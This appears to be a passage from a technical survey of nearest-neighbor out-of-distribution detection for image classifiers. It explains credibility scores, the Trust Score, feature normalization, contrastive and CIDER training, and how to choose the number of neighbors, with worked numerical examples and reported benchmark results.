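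Credibility is a p-value that ranks an input among familiar ones, but it is also easily mistaken for the probability that a prediction is correct. There is no reason to expect it to match accuracy. For example, if 60% of the calibration examples have neighbors that all belong to the right class, a familiar digit with one neighbor from another class has a credibility of 40%, although its classification is almost certainly correct. Papernot and McDaniel compared credibility with accuracy using reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against a score and show a straight diagonal if the two match. Softmax confidence came closer to the diagonal than credibility did. They replied that softmax confidence is above 80% for nearly all test images, whereas credibility on SVHN spreads over the whole range.

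The neighbors' labels helped find errors in the data. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images that the method assigned, with high credibility, to a class other than the official one. In MNIST and SVHN, they found images with wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a house number 5 labeled as a 1. They found none among the traffic signs.

The neighbors themselves can help explain a prediction. An ImageNet classifier labeled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball." In the last hidden layer, the photograph's ten nearest training images from that class showed basketball players, often with the ball in the air, as in the photograph. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbors to tennis players on green courts. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the original prediction.

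They also hoped deep k-nearest neighbors would resist images altered to fool a network. On SVHN images altered by one standard technique, the plain network classified 4.7% correctly and deep k-nearest neighbors 80.5%, because the neighbors in early layers still came from the original class. With another technique, the method classified only 17.9% correctly. An attack aimed at the first layer's output succeeded on 70.0% of SVHN images, though many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too. Later work questioned the method's resistance to such attacks.

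### Why agreement can mislead

Every input has k nearest neighbors at each layer, however poorly they match it. If they all belong to one class, the count of neighbors from other classes is zero. Every calibration count is at least zero, so the p-value for that class is 1 and credibility is 100%. The calculation doesn't use the distances, so an input far from all training data can get the highest possible credibility. This could happen to the airplane shown to the cat-dog network if its embedding lay far out on the dogs' side, where all its nearest neighbors are dogs.

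The opposite error can also occur, when a familiar input gets a low credibility. A digit halfway between a four and a nine may have very close neighbors, because many people write such digits, but its credibility is low if those neighbors belong to both classes. Label agreement measures how ambiguous an input is among the known classes. An operator may want to abstain on ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, but only distance from the training data directly measures unfamiliarity.

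Bahri and colleagues make a similar objection to softmax probabilities. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, a low maximum can come from an unfamiliar input or from a familiar one that fits two classes. Neighbor labels have the same limitation, since the counts per class always add up to 300 in the example above.

Searching every layer reduces the problem. An unfamiliar image gets full credibility only if its neighbors have the same label at every layer, which is hard to achieve in the early ones. Papernot and McDaniel found that even familiar images have neighbors from more classes in early layers than in late ones. An image of a letter might have neighbors from a single digit in the last layer, but having neighbors from several digits in the first would still lower its credibility. This is probably why the method worked on NotMNIST. It depends on unfamiliar images having neighbors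 with different labels in at least one layer, which the method doesn't guarantee.

### The Trust Score: a ratio of distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues kept the classes but compared distances to them. Their Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced to find misclassified inputs, takes three steps:

1. In each class, remove the training examples with the largest distances to their tenth-nearest neighbor in that class. These are likely to be outliers. The share to remove is chosen by cross-validation.
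2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

If the network predicts "cat" for an input that is 1 unit from the nearest cat and 3 units from the nearest dog, the score is 3. If the distances are reversed, the score is one third, a warning that the network chose a class other than the closest one.

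The ratio is low for remote inputs, but it is also low for ambiguous ones. Suppose every stored cat has a dog within 4 units. An input 1 unit from the nearest cat is then at most 5 units from the nearest dog, so its score can be as high as 5. An input 40 units from the nearest cat is at most 44 units from the nearest dog, so its score can't exceed 1.1. Very remote inputs therefore always score about 1 or lower, which is an improvement on label agreement. But a familiar input halfway between the two classes also scores about 1, so the ratio alone doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

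Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high score means that the network agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. The error in estimating the dense part of each class depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, even when some of the data are noise spread over the full space. But the error bound still shrinks slowly, because one of its terms is proportional to $n^{-1/(2d)}$. For 50,000 examples on a ten-dimensional surface, this factor is 0.58, which must then be multiplied by an unknown constant.

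In tests on five small datasets with three types of classifier, the Trust Score was better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate, and it mostly disappeared on image networks. Jiang and colleagues tried several layers of networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and concluded that the score may offer little or no improvement on high-dimensional data. They called the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. None of these experiments involved unfamiliar classes, so they don't show how well the score would detect OOD inputs.

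A later experiment suggests that class labels can help if they determine which distances to measure. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used about twenty out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, including the Trust Score, to straighten rotated or distorted images. The system tries many transformations of an image and gives the network the version with the lowest OOD score. Scores based on neighbor distance worked best overall. Plain neighbor distance was best on MNIST, while a per-class version was best on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. On photographs of rotated objects, the per-class version raised one network's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, compared with 48.3% for energy, a score computed from the network's class scores. But ranking versions of the same image is a different task from separating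 familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### Distance in borrowed features

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) detected anomalies without class labels for the normal images. They took a network already trained on labeled ImageNet photographs and, without training it further, used it to compute embeddings of a set of normal images. The anomaly score of a new image is the average squared distance from its embedding to the k nearest of these embeddings.

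In the standard test, one CIFAR-10 class counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The method's AUROC, averaged over the ten choices of normal class, was 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the best competing method, a network trained to recognize how an image had been rotated and shifted. Part of this success may come from ImageNet's labels, which cover many of the same animals and vehicles, so the network had already learned to separate them. But the ImageNet features also worked on images unlike those in ImageNet. On aerial photographs, AUROC was 92.2% against 83.2% for the competing method, and on microscope images of white blood cells it was 82.9% against 60.5%.

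The task is much harder when the normal data contain many classes, as a classifier's training data do. When Bergman and colleagues treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous, average AUROC fell to 71.7%. The features were of the same kind, but the anomalous class could now resemble any of nine normal classes. A competing method based on image transformations scored 61.7%.

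They also considered training sets that contain some anomalies, where clustered anomalies can be each other's nearest neighbors. To address this, they computed each training image's distance to the rest, discarded the half with the largest distances, and built the memory bank from the remaining images. This noticeably reduced the damage from the anomalies. Discarding half the images does little harm with this method, because it performed well on CIFAR-10 with as few as ten normal images.

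Later that year, *PANDA* (2020) used the method as a simple baseline for detecting anomalous images. It also described a counterpart that finds the anomalous part of an image by computing a neighbor distance for each pixel, using features from several layers.

### Distance in a classifier's own layers

In 2021, Bahri and colleagues used neighbors' distances for OOD detection with a trained classifier. Their method searches several layers, as Papernot and McDaniel's does, but ignores the neighbors' labels. Sun and colleagues later described their own 2022 paper as the first study of the distance-based approach.

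Distances at different layers have different scales, so averaging them directly would let the layer with the largest numbers dominate. Bahri and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the average for that layer. If $r_k^{(i)}(x)$ is the distance to the k-th neighbor at layer i, and $Q_i$ is its average over the training examples, with each example excluded from its own search, the score over M layers is

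$$T(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{r_k^{(i)}(x)}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the average distance is 2 at one layer and 40 at another, and a new input has distances of 4 and 60. Dividing each distance by its layer's average gives 2 and 1.5, and the score is their mean, 1.75. At the first layer, the input is twice as far from its neighbor as a training example typically is, which a plain average of 4 and 60 would hide.

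They used k = 1 throughout and trained the networks with label smoothing. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton had shown in 2019 that label smoothing draws the embeddings of each class into a tighter cluster.

In the two cases that Bahri and colleagues plotted, label smoothing shortened the neighbor distances of both familiar and unfamiliar images, but those of familiar images more. This agrees with the assumption behind their theorem on label smoothing, though it doesn't establish the precise geometry the proof requires. Across 31 pairs of training data and OOD data, smoothing raised the AUROC of neighbor distance in 26 and lowered it in five. The largest gains were on SVHN, where AUROC against CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 72.2% to 85.5%.

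Averaging over layers helped less. On networks trained on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the penultimate layer alone did about as well as the average of three layers. On a network trained to tell whether a face is smiling, the penultimate layer did clearly better than the average of four, with an AUROC of 76.0% compared with 69.2% when the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs. The layer of class scores, which was included in that average, reached only 56.6% by itself. That layer only has to separate two classes, so it probably retains little other information about the image.

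### Label agreement against distance

The same experiments also tested a version of Papernot and McDaniel's method with k = 50. With label smoothing, distance had the higher AUROC in 20 of the 31 pairs and label agreement in ten, with one tie. Without smoothing, distance was ahead in 17 pairs and behind in 14. The table shows some of the larger differences and some exceptions.

| Network trained on | OOD images | Distance, with smoothing | Distance, without | Label agreement |
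|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | EMNIST digits | 99.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96.0% | 98.0% | 58.7% |
| SVHN | CelebA (faces) | 90.6% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 72.2% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 38.1% | 38.4% | 63.5% |

Distance did best where the unfamiliar images were plainly different from the training data, such as digits shown to a network trained only on clothing. A digit can be far from every garment and still have neighbors mostly from one class, perhaps trousers for a 1. In that case, label agreement misses it. Where label agreement did better, the unfamiliar images may have been close to stored examples from several classes. That would fit the results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose photographs look alike, but the AUROC figures alone can't confirm it.

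Bahri and colleagues conjecture from these results that distance detects OOD inputs better than the neighbors' labels do. But the label method used 50 neighbors and cosine similarity, while the distance method used one neighbor and Euclidean distance. To isolate the effect of labels, both scores would have to use the same neighbors.

A one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around the training data, offers a cleaner comparison. Bahri and colleagues fitted one to each layer and combined the layers as they had for neighbor distance. Distance had the higher AUROC in all 31 pairs, so the neighbor search itself contributed to the results, not only the embeddings. Maximum softmax probability, however, beat smoothed distance in seven pairs, four of them on CIFAR-10 networks.

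Some of the low scores are arguably the right result, because several of the "unfamiliar" sets were mirror images of the familiar test images. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and all the methods scored close to 50% on mirrored CIFAR-10 images.

The AUROC was 38.1% for house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network. A value below 50% means that the house numbers usually lay closer to the training photographs than new CIFAR-10 photographs did. An operator who set a threshold on familiar images would have accepted most of the house numbers. Label smoothing made no difference, and maximum softmax probability reached 72.5% on the same images. The length of the embeddings may be part of the reason. Bahri and colleagues measured Euclidean distance without dividing the embeddings by their length, so an image that activates the network only weakly can have a short embedding and a small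 distance to stored examples, even if its direction matches none of them well.

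## Normalized features make the distance work, 2022

When Bahri and colleagues showed house numbers to a CIFAR-10 network in 2021, neighbor distance reached an AUROC of only 38.1%. A year later, Sun and colleagues reported 95.5% for the same two datasets. The most important change was probably that they divided each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. Their network, training and number of neighbors also differed, so no single change explains the whole gap.

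Papernot and McDaniel had already compared the directions of feature vectors, and Bahri and colleagues had already measured distances. Sun and colleagues combined normalized features with neighbor distance and tested the combination on much larger data.

### The study and its key test

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 512 features in its penultimate layer. The ImageNet experiments, which covered 1,000 classes, used a larger ResNet-50 with 2,048. The experiments tested each network after ordinary training with cross-entropy, a loss that rewards a high probability for the correct class, and after supervised contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 were house numbers, textures and three collections of scenes. For ImageNet they were animals and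 plants, textures and two collections of scenes, all from categories not in ImageNet.

Neighbor distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier. Sun and colleagues computed the score with and without normalization on one model, the contrastively trained ImageNet network, and found that normalization lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points.

FPR95 averaged 38.5% on this network with normalization, so it must have been about 99.5% without normalization. That is worse than chance, because a random score that accepts 95% of familiar images also accepts 95% of unfamiliar ones. Almost no unfamiliar images were as far away, by raw distance, as the farthest 5% of familiar images.

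### How length distorts the distance

The distance between two vectors u and v depends on their lengths and on the angle θ between them:

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

Rearranging the right side separates the effects of length and direction:

$$\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = (\lVert u\rVert - \lVert v\rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

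The term for direction contains both lengths as factors. Two long vectors can therefore be far apart even if they point in similar directions, while two short ones are close together wherever they point. An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking of a familiar and an unfamiliar input:

| Input | Its length | Length of nearest stored vector | Cosine | Raw distance | Normalized distance |
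|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| OOD | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.00 |

The squared raw distance of the ID input is 2 × 20 × 20 × 0.2 = 160, all of it due to the difference in direction. For the OOD input, the difference in length contributes 16 and the difference in direction contributes 2 × 6 × 10 × 0.5 = 60, for a total of 76. The OOD input differs much more in direction from its neighbor, but its feature vector is so short that its raw distance is smaller, making it look more familiar than the ID input.

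This error happens only if some vectors in the memory bank are short. If every stored vector had length 20, the OOD input would be at least 14 from all of them, and the raw distances would rank the two inputs correctly. But Sun and colleagues measured the distance to the 1,000th neighbor among more than a million stored images, so about one short vector in a thousand could cause the error. Even an input that hardly activated the network, with a length near zero, would be only about 10 from a stored vector of length 10.

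Normalization replaces each vector with one of length 1 that points in the same direction. The formula then reduces to

$$\lVert \hat u - \hat v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

which gives the distances in the last column, √0.4 = 0.63 and √1 = 1.00. (The example assumes that the same stored vectors remain the nearest ones. In general, normalization can change which neighbors are closest.)

The normalized distance falls as the cosine rises. Sorting stored vectors from smallest to largest distance therefore gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest cosine, and the k-th neighbor is the same either way. If $c_k$ is the cosine with that neighbor, the score is $\sqrt{2 - 2c_k}$, so both measures also rank new inputs the same way. A detector that flags distances above 0.63 flags the same inputs as one that flags cosines below 0.80, and the two have identical AUROC and FPR95.

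The equivalence doesn't quite extend to averages over several neighbors. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.7 and 0.7, but the corresponding distances average 0.72 for the first pair and 0.77 for the second.

### Whether unfamiliar inputs have shorter features

Sun and colleagues found that their network produced longer feature vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and they cite two earlier papers that report the same. Ordinary training plausibly explains this. Apart from a constant, a class score is the dot product of the feature vector and that class's weight vector, so doubling the feature vector's length doubles every score. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, while scores of 4 and 2 give it 88%. Once the feature vector points in the right direction, making it longer therefore keeps lowering the loss.

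*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses this effect to build a detector. The detector measures the length of the features in one block of layers and treats short features as a sign of unfamiliarity. To choose the block without OOD data, the method creates artificial unfamiliar images from the training images and picks the block with the largest ratio of familiar to artificial feature lengths. But the paper notes that unrecognizable images can strongly activate a network.

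Park and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct support for the premise in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*. They found that as a network learns to classify, its hidden features become longer for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The difference remained even when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shortened the features overall.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that this does not hold in general. They measured feature lengths in a range of publicly available ImageNet networks, with and without pretraining on other data. Unfamiliar photographs from NINCO, a collection cleaned of images that show ImageNet classes, often had longer features than the ImageNet photographs. Artificial images, such as random noise, tended to have short features. Müller and Hein note that Park and colleagues had mostly used simple networks with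 strong over-training.

Both findings can be correct for the networks each group tested. The 2025 result is more relevant to someone adding a detector to an existing network, since it comes from the kinds of networks people download and use.

Normalization can work even if the premise is false. If the OOD input in the example had length 25 and its nearest stored vector had length 20, again with a cosine of 0.5, its raw distance would be 22.9, correctly larger than the ID input's 12.6, and its normalized distance would still be 1.00. Normalized distance orders the inputs correctly in both cases because the directions differ, whereas the order given by raw distance depends on the lengths. If the directions didn't differ, normalization could remove the only useful signal.

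The benefit should therefore vary from network to network, and the 61.05 points may be unusually large. Müller and Hein tested normalization with a Gaussian score on 44 ImageNet networks. It lowered FPR95 by 51.0 points on a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, but by only 7.6 points on average, and no other network improved by more than 17.1. One possible reason for the large drop on that ResNet-50 is that the contrastive loss depends only on the directions of its embeddings, so training does little to control their lengths directly. Neighbor distance may gain a different amount than the Gaussian score on the other 43 networks, but these results are a good reason not to expect 61 points.

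### What normalization discards

Normalization removes the length of the features but hardly affects which class the network predicts. If we ignore the constants added to the class scores, dividing the features by their length divides every class score by the same number, so the highest score stays the highest. Normalization does remove information about how strongly the image activated the network, which helps determine how confident the prediction is. *Block Selection Method* also mentions reports from face recognition that feature length reflects image quality.

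Normalizing features discards their length, which can prevent false alarms. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a detector could otherwise flag a perfect picture of a cat merely because its features are unusually long. The study estimated feature density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple one. Normalizing the features first substantially improved detection of far-OOD images. It also made the estimated density correlate with classification accuracy and with the original feature length. Since the flow no longer had access to the length, direction must retain some of the same information.

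Other detectors try to use length more carefully. To improve on the ordinary norm, Park and colleagues proposed the negative-aware norm, which also takes account of how many neurons are inactive:

$$\lVert z\rVert_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert_1}{\lVert z\rVert_0}$$

The score divides the sum of the absolute feature values by the number of nonzero features, which gives the average strength of the active neurons. If the absolute values add up to 60 for each of two images, but 300 neurons are active for one and 100 for the other, their scores are 0.2 and 0.6. A higher score is supposed to indicate a familiar image, since a trained network should activate some neurons strongly for such an image and switch others off.

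*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) applied this score to object detection, where a system must locate objects in an image as well as name them. The score picked out unknown objects that the system's confidence scores missed, but sometimes also edges and small fragments of background. In this setting, a high score can indicate that something resembles an object, whether or not the system was trained on its class. This helps find unknown objects, but it isn't the same as measuring familiarity.

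Feature length may be more dependable as a score when the network is trained for that use. Müller and Hein describe two such methods from 2024, one by Regmi and colleagues and one by Haas and colleagues. Both train a network on normalized features and then use the length before normalization as the OOD score. Without such training, an operator who has only familiar data can't know whether unfamiliar inputs will have longer or shorter features. The operator could flag both unusually long and unusually short features, but would miss any unfamiliar input whose features are of ordinary length.

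### Compact classes

Normalization can help only if the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs point in different directions. Cross-entropy training doesn't require a class's embeddings to point in nearly the same direction, as long as the correct class clearly scores highest. If a class's embeddings are widely spread, its test images are far from their nearest neighbors, which raises the threshold and lets in more unfamiliar images.

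Supervised contrastive training, which Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this directly. During training, a small additional network called the projection head turns the penultimate features into a shorter vector, here with 128 numbers, and the system normalizes it. If $z_i$ is the normalized vector of image i, the loss for that image is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

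P(i) contains the other images of the same class in the current training batch, and a runs over all other images in the batch. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar directions, and is unrelated to the detection threshold. Sun and colleagues used τ = 0.1, which makes an image with a cosine of 0.9 count about 55 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5. The loss is low when images of the same class have much higher cosines with each other than with the rest of the batch.

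The table shows how FPR95 for normalized neighbor distance changed with the type of training.

| Network trained on | OOD images | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 26.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (Places365) | 47.8% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of all five sets | 29.15% | 11.07% |
| ImageNet | Animals and plants | 59.8% | 30.2% |
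| ImageNet | Textures | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| ImageNet | Average of all four sets | 54.7% | 38.5% |

On CIFAR-10, contrastive training reduced the average error by more than half and helped on every dataset. On ImageNet, it helped on three of the four datasets but made textures harder to detect.

The contrastive loss may not explain all of the improvement, because the CIFAR-10 network trained with it made 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. It also classified familiar images slightly better (95.1% against 94.2%). In Sun and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the classes look more compact after contrastive training, but such maps distort distances, so the detection results are better evidence.

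### Which features to compare

In the ImageNet test, neighbor distance worked better on the penultimate features than on the projection head's output for all four sets of unfamiliar images, even though the contrastive loss acts on that output. Sun and colleagues think this is because the penultimate features preserve more information, with 2,048 numbers compared with the head's 128. The contrastive loss also encourages the head to discard details that don't help separate the known classes, and some of those details may reveal that an image is unfamiliar.

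Capping extreme values can improve even normalized penultimate features. Unfamiliar images sometimes produce extremely high values in a few features, and normalization doesn't change the proportions between features. If 100 features equal 1 and one equals 20, that one feature accounts for 400/500, or 80%, of the squared length and largely determines the direction. Capping all features at 2 would reduce its share to about 4%. When Sun and colleagues added this kind of capping, called activation rectification, to their ImageNet detector, FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

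### CIDER: spreading the classes apart

Ordinary contrastive training still left familiar and unfamiliar images fairly close together. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), Ming, Sun and colleagues report that the average angle between the two groups on CIFAR-10 was only 29.86 degrees, a distance of 0.52 on a sphere of radius 1. They argue that unfamiliar images tend to land between the known classes, so moving those classes apart should make such images easier to detect.

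The paper's example is a fox shown to a network that knows cats and dogs. If the two class centers are 40 degrees apart and the fox lands halfway between them, it is 20 degrees from each, a distance of 0.35. If the centers were 90 degrees apart, the fox would be 45 degrees from each, a distance of 0.77. Moving the classes apart doesn't help if the network places the fox among the dogs instead of between the two classes.

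Their training method, CIDER, gives each class c a prototype $\mu_c$, a vector of length 1 that represents the average direction of its embeddings. After seeing an embedding z from that class, the system updates the prototype to a weighted average of its old value and z, and normalizes the result. Training then combines two losses. The compactness loss draws each embedding toward the prototype of its own class:

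$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot \mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau)}$$

Here N is the number of embeddings, C the number of classes, and c(i) the class of embedding i. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes a and b away from each other:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{a=1}^{C} \log\left(\frac{\sum_{b \neq a}\exp(\mu_a \cdot \mu_b/\tau)}{C-1}\right)$$

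With τ = 0.1, a pair of prototypes with a cosine of 0.5 contributes e⁵, or 148, to the inner sum, while a pair at right angles contributes 1. The loss therefore comes mostly from classes that are too close together. For ten classes, it is lowest when every pair of prototypes is about 96 degrees apart. The full objective is the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss.

The compactness loss follows from modeling each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a round Gaussian. Its density is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c \cdot z)$, where κ = 1/τ determines how tightly the class clusters around its prototype. After training, the detector scores new inputs by neighbor distance and doesn't use this model.

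Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with supervised contrastive training on CIFAR-100, using the same type of network and neighbor distance for both. Average FPR95 fell from 60.22% to 46.89%. About half of the drop came from one collection of scenes, where FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%. On another, Places365, FPR95 barely changed (80.7% to 79.6%), and AUROC fell from 77.6% to 73.4%. Average AUROC rose only from 86.1% to 87.7%, so overall ranking improved much less than performance at the 95% threshold.

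### When classes become too tight

Making classes more compact without also separating them further may harm detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested center loss, a penalty that pulls each embedding toward the average of its class. Unlike CIDER, it has no term that pushes the classes apart. Ray trained CIFAR-10 networks using cross-entropy loss, with and without this penalty. Removing the penalty raised average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%, although classification accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. Detection improved on house numbers, a selection of CIFAR-100 classes and random noise.

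The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. Five runs with center loss had an average AUROC of 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best reached 94.5%. Ray trained the version without center loss only once, and it reached 94.8%. That is higher than all five, which is suggestive, but one run can't establish the effect. The description of the results is also unreliable in places. For example, the text describes a decline in average AUROC when house numbers were left out of one training stage, but the figures show a slight rise.

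The experiment also didn't apply neighbor distance to these networks. Its detector used a small network, trained on familiar images, house numbers and noise, to combine a Gaussian distance on normalized features with two other measurements. One of Ray's explanations is that tight classes make the covariance matrix of the features hard to estimate. This explanation applies to the Gaussian distance but not to neighbor distance, which doesn't use one.

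Ray's other explanation, which could apply to both, is that very tight training compresses the space between classes, where unfamiliar inputs may land. The measurements don't clearly support this. With center loss, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the classes became better separated by that measure. But the ratio describes only familiar images. A network that learns to ignore every difference among dogs may also ignore the differences between a dog and a fox, and would then place the fox closer to the dogs.

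Bahri and colleagues' theorem on label smoothing assumes this does not happen. CIDER's dispersion loss makes it less likely for inputs that land between classes, while center loss does nothing specifically to prevent it.

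## How many neighbors to use

The score is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest stored example, and the user has to choose k because the training data don't determine it. Published values range from 1 to 1,000. A small k lets the score follow fine local detail, but one odd stored example can distort it. Single examples hardly matter when k is large, but the neighbors then include examples from other classes, and members of small classes start to look unfamiliar.

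Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Variance is how much the score would change with a different random training sample from the same source. It is largest at k = 1, where the score depends on the position of a single stored example. Bias is the score's average error across such samples, which arises because the ball that reaches the k-th neighbor covers a region of uneven density. It tends to grow with k because a larger k needs a larger ball.

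### Stray examples and small classes

Suppose an unfamiliar image's embedding is 0.2 from that of one corrupted training image and at least 0.9 from every other stored embedding. If the threshold is 0.7, a detector with k = 1 accepts the image, and one with k = 2 flags it. Twenty near-copies of the corrupted image in the training set would make the detector accept the unfamiliar image at every k up to 20.

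The score ignores labels, so a wrong label can harm it only indirectly, if training on that label distorts the embedding. An image that belongs to none of the classes, such as an airplane filed under "dog," is a problem whatever its label, because it makes other airplanes look familiar.

A large k can make the detector reject typical members of classes with fewer than k stored examples. Suppose a class has 40 stored examples and k = 50. At least ten of a new member's 50 nearest neighbors must then come from other classes. If all 40 examples lie within 0.4 of the new member and the nearest example from another class is 0.9 away, its score is at least 0.9, however typical it is. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector rejects every such member. With k = 30, their scores would be at most 0.4, and the detector would accept them.

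This does not show up in the overall false alarm rate. If the small class supplies 1% of familiar inputs and all of them are refused, they make up a fifth of the 5% that the threshold allows, and the total is still 5%. An operator would have to count refusals class by class to notice.

In effect, k sets the size of the smallest isolated group that counts as familiar. A score that ignores labels cannot distinguish a tight cluster of 40 corrupted images from a legitimate class of 40 images, so raising k enough to flag new inputs that resemble the corrupted images also flags new inputs from the class.

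Using neighbors from outside an image's class does less harm when other classes are close by. ImageNet's smallest class has 732 training images, so with k = 1,000 each of its members needs at least 268 neighbors from other classes. But ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so for a dog image, the nearest images of other breeds may be only slightly farther away than those of its own.

### Values in use

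The table compares k with the size of a class and the size of the memory bank. The 2018 values come from Papernot and McDaniel's label-counting classifier, the 2021 value from Bahri and colleagues, and the 2022 values from Sun and colleagues.

| Training data | Year | k | Examples per class | k as share of a class | k as share of the memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2018 | 75 per layer | about 6,000 | 1.3% | 0.13% |
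| Traffic signs | 2018 | 75 per layer | about 900 | 8% | 0.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2022 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2022 | 200 | 500 | 40% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 2022 | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 78% | 0.08% |

The 2018 classifier needs many neighbors because its credibility score depends on how many neighbors have the wrong label. With k = 1 and four layers, that count can only range from 0 to 4, so credibility can take only five values. With k = 75, the count can take 301 values. This reason for using many neighbors doesn't apply to distances, which vary continuously even when k is 1.

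The number of examples per class doesn't explain the 2022 values. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes. If k scaled with class size, it would fall from 50 on CIFAR-10 to 5 on CIFAR-100, but it rose to 200. Across the three datasets, k varies by a factor of nearly 80 as a share of a class (1% to 78%), but only by a factor of five as a share of the memory bank (0.08% to 0.4%).

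Three values from a coarse list can't establish a rule, but k as a share of the bank looks like a better starting point for a new dataset than k itself. On ImageNet, the k = 50 used for CIFAR-10 would be 0.004% of the bank, a twentieth of the share that Sun and colleagues chose.

### What happens when k changes

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k on their contrastively trained ImageNet network: 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. They repeated the sweep with 1%, 10%, 50% and all of the training images in the memory bank, using five random seeds. The average FPR95 was lowest at k = 1,000 with all of the images and at k = 10 with 1% of them.

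Bahri and colleagues got a different answer from two smaller tests. They showed clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to one trained on house numbers. In both cases AUROC fell steadily as k increased, though only slightly. They therefore recommend k = 1, which is also faster in most large-scale search systems. (Sun and colleagues found that k made little difference to speed as long as it stayed below about 1,000.)

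In a third experiment, reported in *Beyond Known Fakes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), k = 1 was the only value that did badly. The paper uses neighbor distance to recognize AI-generated images. Its memory bank holds 3,000 images from one known generator. The system passes each test image through that generator, which gives real photographs the generator's typical traces and moves them close to the stored images. Images from other generators already carry their own traces, so they should stay farther away.

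Accuracy was stable for k = 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 but clearly lower for k = 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stray points in the memory bank that happened to lie close to some images from an unknown generator, the same error as in the corrupted-image example. But they had first reduced the features to two dimensions, where a few stray points can lie near a much larger share of the inputs than in hundreds of dimensions. The drop in accuracy at k = 1 may therefore be unusually large.

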